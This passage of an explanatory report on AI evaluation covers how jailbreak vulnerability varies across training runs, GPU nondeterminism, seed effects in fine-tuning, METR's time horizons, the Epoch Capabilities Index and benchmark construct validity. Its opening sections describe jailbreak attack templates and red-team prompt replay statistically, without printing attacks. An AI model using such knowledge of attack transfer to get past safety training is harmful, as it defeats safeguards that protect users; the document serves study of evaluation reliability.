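The study's title makes a stronger claim than these figures support. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and the most effective prompts for one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. Much of this agreement arises because some attacks are strong against every model and some requests are easy for every model to refuse. To remove these effects, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, reusable texts that an attacker can wrap around any request. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard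 each request was to refuse, and subtracted both. This widened the gap in correlation between pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and pairs that did not from 0.210 to 0.525. Broadly the same attacks are thus strong against models from separate runs, but the combinations of template and request that work differ much more.

### Failure rates and attack rankings

A model's training data affects how often it breaks much more than it affects which prompts break it. The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in average vulnerability between models, though the 95% interval is wide, from 12% to 70%. The rest comes from chance during training, with 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the post-training seed.

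One model's average vulnerability typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its recipe, which is about as much as the recipes differ from each other. If a researcher compared two recipes by testing one model from each, the gap would have to exceed about 9.5 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.44) to be significant at the 5% level. With three pretraining runs per recipe, about 5.5 points would be enough. Adding prompts would barely help, because most of the error comes from the training runs. When Chang and colleagues compared recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite order to the averages of all six models per recipe.

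Rankings of attacks were even less stable. The most effective template stayed the same in 67% of model pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Small samples explain some of these changes, since each template's success rate was measured on only 5 to 24 prompts, but they cannot explain the gap between 67% and 27% because the sample sizes were the same in both comparisons. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time after a new post-training seed and 25.3% of the time after a new pretraining run.

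A model's pattern of weaknesses is distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run it came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for the most similar pattern among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run all 75 times, and 50 random prompts were enough to find it 98% of the time. When a model came from an unfamiliar run, they identified its data recipe in only 24 of 50 cases.

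### Why the same seed can give a different model

Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed, and the repeats did not closely reproduce the first run, even though a seed in this suite fixes both the initial weights and the order of the training data. After post-training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. That is much closer to the 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that shared a run.

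The runs differ because of rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into thousands of parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the hardware, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains. With some GPU routines, the order can vary between runs even on the same machine. Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller but does not guarantee identical results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

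Training magnifies these differences because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the weights of same-seed runs differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. After a full run of 69,369 steps, the rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. Two post-trained copies of one pretrained model may stay so similar because they only separate after the sensitive phase.

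It seems to matter little whether the randomness comes from the initial weights or the data order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final error of small models had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Chang and colleagues found that two runs with the same initial weights or the same data order were no more alike in their weaknesses than runs that shared neither.

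Engineers can prevent the rounding differences by fixing the order of every sum. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this throughout the training software for its V4 model. *OPEN-1B* provides a tool for auditing any step of a model's pretraining on ordinary hardware, which would help an outsider confirm that a developer trained a model as described. But a developer who reproduces a run exactly gets the same model again and learns nothing about the many others that the recipe could have produced.

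Rounding is also a likely reason why a finished checkpoint's answers vary at temperature zero. They can differ between types of GPU too, which makes it harder for an auditor to replay a model's responses. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites differences of up to nine points in one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy across batch sizes and GPU set-ups. A mitigation method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) produced identical results on three generations of GPU for one major type of layer.

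### Seed effects in fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purpose. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each setup with five random seeds and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama scored 0.73 or 0.82 after four passes through the same data, depending on the seed.

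That gap is the largest in the study, and randomness in the model's answers probably contributed to it. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness for both models on both datasets, so the direction of the effect was much more stable than its size. One run of each setup would have shown that fine-tuning weakened the safeguards, but would not have been enough to measure by how much.

Seed effects differ considerably between studies. *DACE* (2026) compares two safety training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model with three seeds each. On two tests with adversarial prompts, the standard deviations were below 0.8 points, while the methods differed by 2.4 and 2.9 points. In *SafeEvo* (2026), attack success rates on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had spreads of 2.4 to 7.0 points. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), certain cognitive biases almost vanished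 with some fine-tuning seeds and were much stronger with others, although averages over seeds gave a stable pattern.

Researchers therefore cannot rely on another study's estimate of how much results vary between training seeds. They have to repeat the training, which many cannot afford. In *SHARD* (2026), for example, the developers of a safety method could not repeat its training with several seeds on every model. They instead sampled new answers from the same trained models, and acknowledged that this was no substitute. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variance between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling variance that the usual error bar is based on.

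### Limits and evidence from larger models

In the jailbreak study, people checked a sample of the judge's labels and confirmed only about 53% of its non-refusal labels. Correcting for this lowers the average vulnerability from 52.8% to 27.8%. The errors could also distort the correlations, because two copies of one pretrained model often write nearly identical responses, and a judge that mislabels one will probably mislabel the other.

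To check whether the effect came from the judge, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. Before correction for noise, the correlation between models that shared a pretraining run was higher than between other models by 0.156 with the human labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294) and by 0.203 with the judge's labels. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from the judge alone, though the judge's labels may overstate it.

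The models also all came from one suite and were post-trained first on example answers and then on preferences between pairs of answers. The gap barely changed when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others (0.178 against 0.175), but they did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Their largest models had a billion parameters. On one data recipe, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Three sizes are too few to show how the gap would change in much larger models.

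Some evidence suggests that the differences between training runs could shrink as models get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next piece of text. After an early period of divergence, larger models grew more alike again, while smaller ones never did. But models that assign similar probabilities to ordinary text may still respond differently to unusual attacks. D'Amour and colleagues found large differences on stress tests between image classifiers that were almost equally accurate on ordinary images.

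Random seeds still affect scores on ordinary benchmarks above a billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight training runs at 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average scores at 3 billion parameters varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, but the estimated effect of a new training method on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

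Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. They concluded that the standard deviation of scores across the models was generally well below the 95% margin of error for a single model's score. But a 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so this comparison understates the effect of the initial weights. The standard deviation across models was larger than the standard error on 5 of the 14 tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, it was 0.87 points, compared with a standard error of 0.55.

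None of these larger-model studies measured refusals. Repeating the jailbreak study at 7 billion parameters would take a lot of compute, since Chang and colleagues estimate that each of Madaan and colleagues' runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Nobody has shown whether two training runs of a leading commercial model would be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. The small-model results are a good reason not to assume that the same jailbreaks would work on both, but they do not show how large the difference would be.

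### Retesting after an update

An update can involve a new pretraining run, further training of the existing model, or only a change in the hardware and software that run it. After a new pretraining run, evaluators should search for new attacks as well as replaying the old ones. Suppose a red team, a group that tries to break a model, has found 100 prompts that each break the old model at least 90% of the time. If the jailbreak study is a guide, only about 61 of them would work that reliably on a model from a new run of the same recipe. The red team chose the prompts because they broke the old model, so replaying them makes the new model look safer by comparison. The developer might mistake this for an improvement, even though the new model could have just as many weaknesses elsewhere.

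When the developer only repeats the post-training with a new seed, the old attacks are a much better guide. But most real updates also change the training data or method, and a model's test results before such an update may not predict its behaviour afterwards. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters on different final batches of text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received text about harmful requests and how to handle them. After identical training on example answers, the two scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Identical training on preferences then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 points in the other.

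*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with reinforcement learning. Three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters showed no difference on a measure of harmful behaviour at the start of training but differed substantially by the end. An evaluator therefore has to test the updated checkpoint, even if the update seems harmless and the previous version passed.

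Changing the hardware or serving software doesn't alter the model's weights, so rerunning part of the original test may be enough to show whether the scores have changed. If they have changed by more than they usually vary between runs, the evaluator should repeat the whole test.

A certificate for a single checkpoint requires only tests of that checkpoint, but it should lapse when the weights change. To certify a training recipe, the issuer would need to test models from several pretraining runs and report how much the results varied. A developer who can afford only one run of its largest model can therefore certify that model but not the recipe used to train it.

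## Turning test scores into a scale of capability

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so it cannot alone show how much models have improved over several years. A test that challenged the models of 2023 would be trivial for those of 2026, and the older models would score near zero on a test hard enough to challenge the newer ones. To compare them, evaluators fit a curve to each model's passes and failures on tasks of varying difficulty and summarize the results as one number. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, introduced the best-known of these measures, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

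### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as possible. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

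Each agent then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR assumes that the chance of success p falls as the task length t grows, following a logistic curve:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and the slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as NIST's mixed model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas NIST estimated it from the models' answers.

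Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. For 80% success, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

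METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise, since similar tasks provide some new information, but less than unrelated ones.

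METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. The interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks the suite contains, as an interval for generalized accuracy does. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

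A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, so it does not have an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

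### How much the horizon depends on METR's choices

In early 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some of the existing ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time of the best horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new suite better but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the new horizons measure a slightly different quantity from the old ones.

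METR also tested its statistical choices. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how far the horizons would move under other reasonable methods, with these results for recent models:

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a regularization error | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Fitting other curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
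| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Lower for most |
| Allowing for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible | Perhaps 20% higher, with 0% to 50% possible |

METR's regularization error was leaving a penalty on steep slopes in its fitting procedure, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

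Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. To show the size of this effect, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. When METR tested the alternatives on task families left out of the fitting, a logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted the results best.

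About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Excluding them cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

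The human completion times may be the weakest part of the data. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the standard estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR warns against relying on the exact figure.

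*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts would instead raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that someone gives up on after five hours may take longer than that. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

The trend is steadier than the individual horizons because some errors affect every horizon equally. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that take eight hours or more. If it had overestimated those tasks by a factor of two but measured the shorter ones correctly, an apparent rise from 4 to 16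 hours would really be a rise from 4 to 8, or one doubling instead of two. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which outsiders cannot check with the published data.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Estimates of capability become much less precise before that point. For example, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and does not take the estimate literally.

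A simplified example shows why the interval becomes so wide. Suppose a model passes half of 31 independent tasks that each take 16 hours, so its estimated horizon is 16 hours. With so few tasks, the 95% margin on its success rate is about 18 points either way. If the slope is 0.6, a true success rate of 32% would put the horizon at about 5 hours, and one of 68% would put it at about 55 hours. For a model in the middle of the suite's range, longer tasks that it nearly always fails would narrow the interval, but METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to do this for a model near the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that when a model solves the hardest tasks, nothing is left to set an upper bound. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable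 with its current tasks.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. To time two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work, and more if some of the specialists failed.

On 20 November 2026, METR released results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Because the tasks are new, the increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 27 hours reflects both progress and the change of test.

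The update also includes tasks that software cannot easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon does not apply to those tasks.

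### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI builds its scale without human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges results from many benchmarks, using a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. The method gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

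The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. It can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. The log-odds are about 2 for 88% and 0 for 50%, so the hard benchmark is about 2 units more difficult. If model B takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, it is about 2 units below A. If model C takes only the hard one and scores 73%, it is about 1 unit above A and 3 above B. The method then predicts that C would score about 95% on the easy benchmark.

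Epoch AI can extend the scale when benchmarks saturate by adding harder ones, as long as some models have taken both the old and the new benchmarks. A nearly saturated benchmark adds little information. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that improves from 3 to 4 units above the benchmark's difficulty gains only 3 percentage points, compared with 23 points for a model that improves from 0 to 1 unit above it.

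The index has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI has to set both by convention. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling those values and halving the slopes. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Forecasters use such rules to estimate horizons for models that METR has not tested, and these estimates are subject to the errors of both scales.

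A model that ranks high on the index may also still not be good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Critics of the time horizon have focused on its tasks and on the people timed doing them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it is hard to draw substantive conclusions from the measure. The tasks have answers that can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely require careful use of limited resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers.

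METR accepts much of this. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, adds that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks. But this author stands by the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so moderate errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. This is a good answer to the complaint about the sample, at least for the trend, but it leaves the complaint about realism open, because progress could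 be slower on messy work than on clean tasks.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar. When others worried that Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks, he pointed out that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. This is correct, but METR's data cannot measure horizons at very high success rates. The METR author estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would have a 99% horizon of zero. The formula gives the 12-hour model above a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

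Companies have begun to publish success rates for their own staff's use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models.

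Naam uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to calculate that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and concludes that the charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

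Different ways of timing people could explain much of the difference in level. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If experts were ten times as fast, a gap of three to four times would remain.

The slower growth is harder to explain away, but it may be specific to high success rates. As a rough check, we can place each of OpenAI's two groups of tasks at the geometric middle of its range and draw a logistic curve through them. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie well outside the two groups' range. If the rough curve is right, agents at OpenAI are becoming able to do longer tasks much faster than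 they are becoming reliable on short ones. METR does not find this difference on its own suite, where the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

### Orderings and equal intervals

A more general objection to capability scales is that test scores may form only an ordinal scale, which puts things in order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also has steps of equal size. One extra point on a benchmark could reflect a trivial improvement at one level and an enormous one at another. If so, benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but not how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up.

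Suppose the best time horizon of any model in four successive periods is 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Progress accelerates when measured in hours, with gains of 1, 2 and 4, but is steady when measured in doublings. Both scales put the models in the same order. An hour is a fixed unit of human time, but nobody knows whether getting from one hour to two takes as much improvement in a model as getting from eight hours to nine, or from eight to sixteen.

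Equal steps on these scales have a definite meaning if the logistic model fits. Each additional point on the ECI, for example, adds the same amount to a model's log-odds of success on a given benchmark, wherever the model starts. The scale is therefore more than a ranking, but equal steps are not necessarily equal in usefulness or danger. A change from 1% to 2% success is about the same size in log-odds as one from 98% to 99%, but the two may matter very differently to a user.

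This distinction affects a prominent claim about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical uncertainty, but its calculation assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Rescaling the index so that each point gained in the earlier period counted 1.9 times as much would make progress steady without changing any model's rank. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement.

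One partial remedy is to look for the same pattern on several scales. Epoch AI did this with four measures of capability. On three of them, reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Agreement among three scales makes it less likely that the acceleration is caused by one scale's units, although all three could exaggerate gains at the upper end in the same way.

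Many useful claims need less than equal intervals:

| Claim | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B on these tasks | An ordering |
| A model is below the level at which extra safeguards apply | An ordering, with the threshold marked on the same scale |
| One developer is eight months behind another | An ordering, because the lag is the time taken to reach the leader's earlier score |
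| The longest task that models complete half the time has doubled in length | A unit of task length, which human time supplies |
| The gap in capability between two developers has halved | Equal intervals |
| Progress is twice as fast as it was two years ago | Equal intervals |

Forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon need a trend that keeps its shape. They do not strictly need equal intervals, because converting both the trend and the target to another scale leaves the date unchanged. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours in November is close to that, although it comes from new tasks. Longer-range forecasts are far more sensitive to the assumed shape. The METR author notes that in one model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,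 changing a single assumption about how growth speeds up moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050.

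## Whether a test measures what its name says

If a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name mostly rewards memory, a capability scale that includes it will rank models partly by memory. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard answer in a paper on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure.

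Cronbach and Meehl placed the construct in a "nomological network", a web of predictions about which characteristics and test results should occur together. For example, people diagnosed with depression should score high on a test of negative emotion. Each prediction that comes true supports the claim that the test measures the construct, and the support is stronger if the result would have been unlikely had the theory been wrong.

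Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane developed the view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this view to AI and write the logic as

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

An evaluator draws a conclusion I from the measured performance M(F) of a set of models F and a set of assumptions A. Suppose a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark. An evaluator who concludes that it will refuse 94% of the public's harmful requests must assume that the prompts resemble those requests, that the judge labels responses correctly, and that the model behaves the same way outside a test. Messick's procedure has four steps: state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

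### Kinds of validity

Researchers have names for the main types of evidence that a test measures what its name says. GSM8K, a widely used set of school math word problems, illustrates them well because it was introduced as a probe of "informal reasoning".

| Kind of validity | What it requires | GSM8K as a test of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The tasks look like the ability | The problems take several steps to solve, so they look like reasoning |
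| Content | The tasks cover every important part of the ability | They cover arithmetic in short stories, but not legal argument or planning |
| Convergent | Scores go together with scores on other tests of the same ability | Models that do well should also do well on other reasoning tests |
| Discriminant | Scores go together less with tests of different abilities | Scores should be less closely related to results on a geography quiz |
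| Criterion | Scores agree with an outside measure that matters to the user | Scores should predict, say, how often a model makes mistakes in a tax return |

Criterion validity includes predictive validity, in which the outside measure is taken after the test. Ecological validity, a related idea, is how closely the test resembles the real setting.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics questions. Its creators attributed its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single score cannot show which of these a model lacks. The questions also require arithmetic, a separate skill. The creators gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark does not require one, so scores can depend on the set-up. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because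 the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues concluded that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but that its link to logical reasoning in general needs a clearer argument.

Safety benchmarks often do a poor job of separating safety from general capability, a problem of discriminant validity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers of about 100 critiques, cites evidence that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". The correlation does not prove that the tests are invalid, since more capable models might be safer in some respects. But if a model's general capability predicts its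 safety score, the score adds little information about safety.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

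The experts answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering the property it set out to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. The main counts were:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they were meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Took all their tasks from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
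| Scored answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that experts disagree about what the term (such as "harmlessness") covers. Since 78.2% of the benchmarks included a definition, only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted one (0.782 × 0.522).

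Reusing human exams to test models can cause problems that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score would not predict its performance on questions with large numbers, which are harder for language models.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

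1. Define the property, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and hold some back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the intended ability.
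8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures that ability.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its main limitation is that it measured what designers reported, and a written justification is neither necessary nor sufficient for a benchmark to be valid. The review does show that users often have no documented reason to trust a benchmark's name, which is a problem for a certificate that relies on it. But Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, go too far when they conclude from the review that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

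### Estimating abilities from many scores

Convergent and discriminant validity are claims about correlations, so researchers can test them statistically. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the review's authors, does this with a latent factor model, a standard tool in psychology:

$$x=Lf+e$$

For each AI model, x is the list of its benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, or factors. L is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The errors e cover anything peculiar to one benchmark, such as confusing instructions. The researcher can observe only x, and estimates the rest from how scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together across many AI models.

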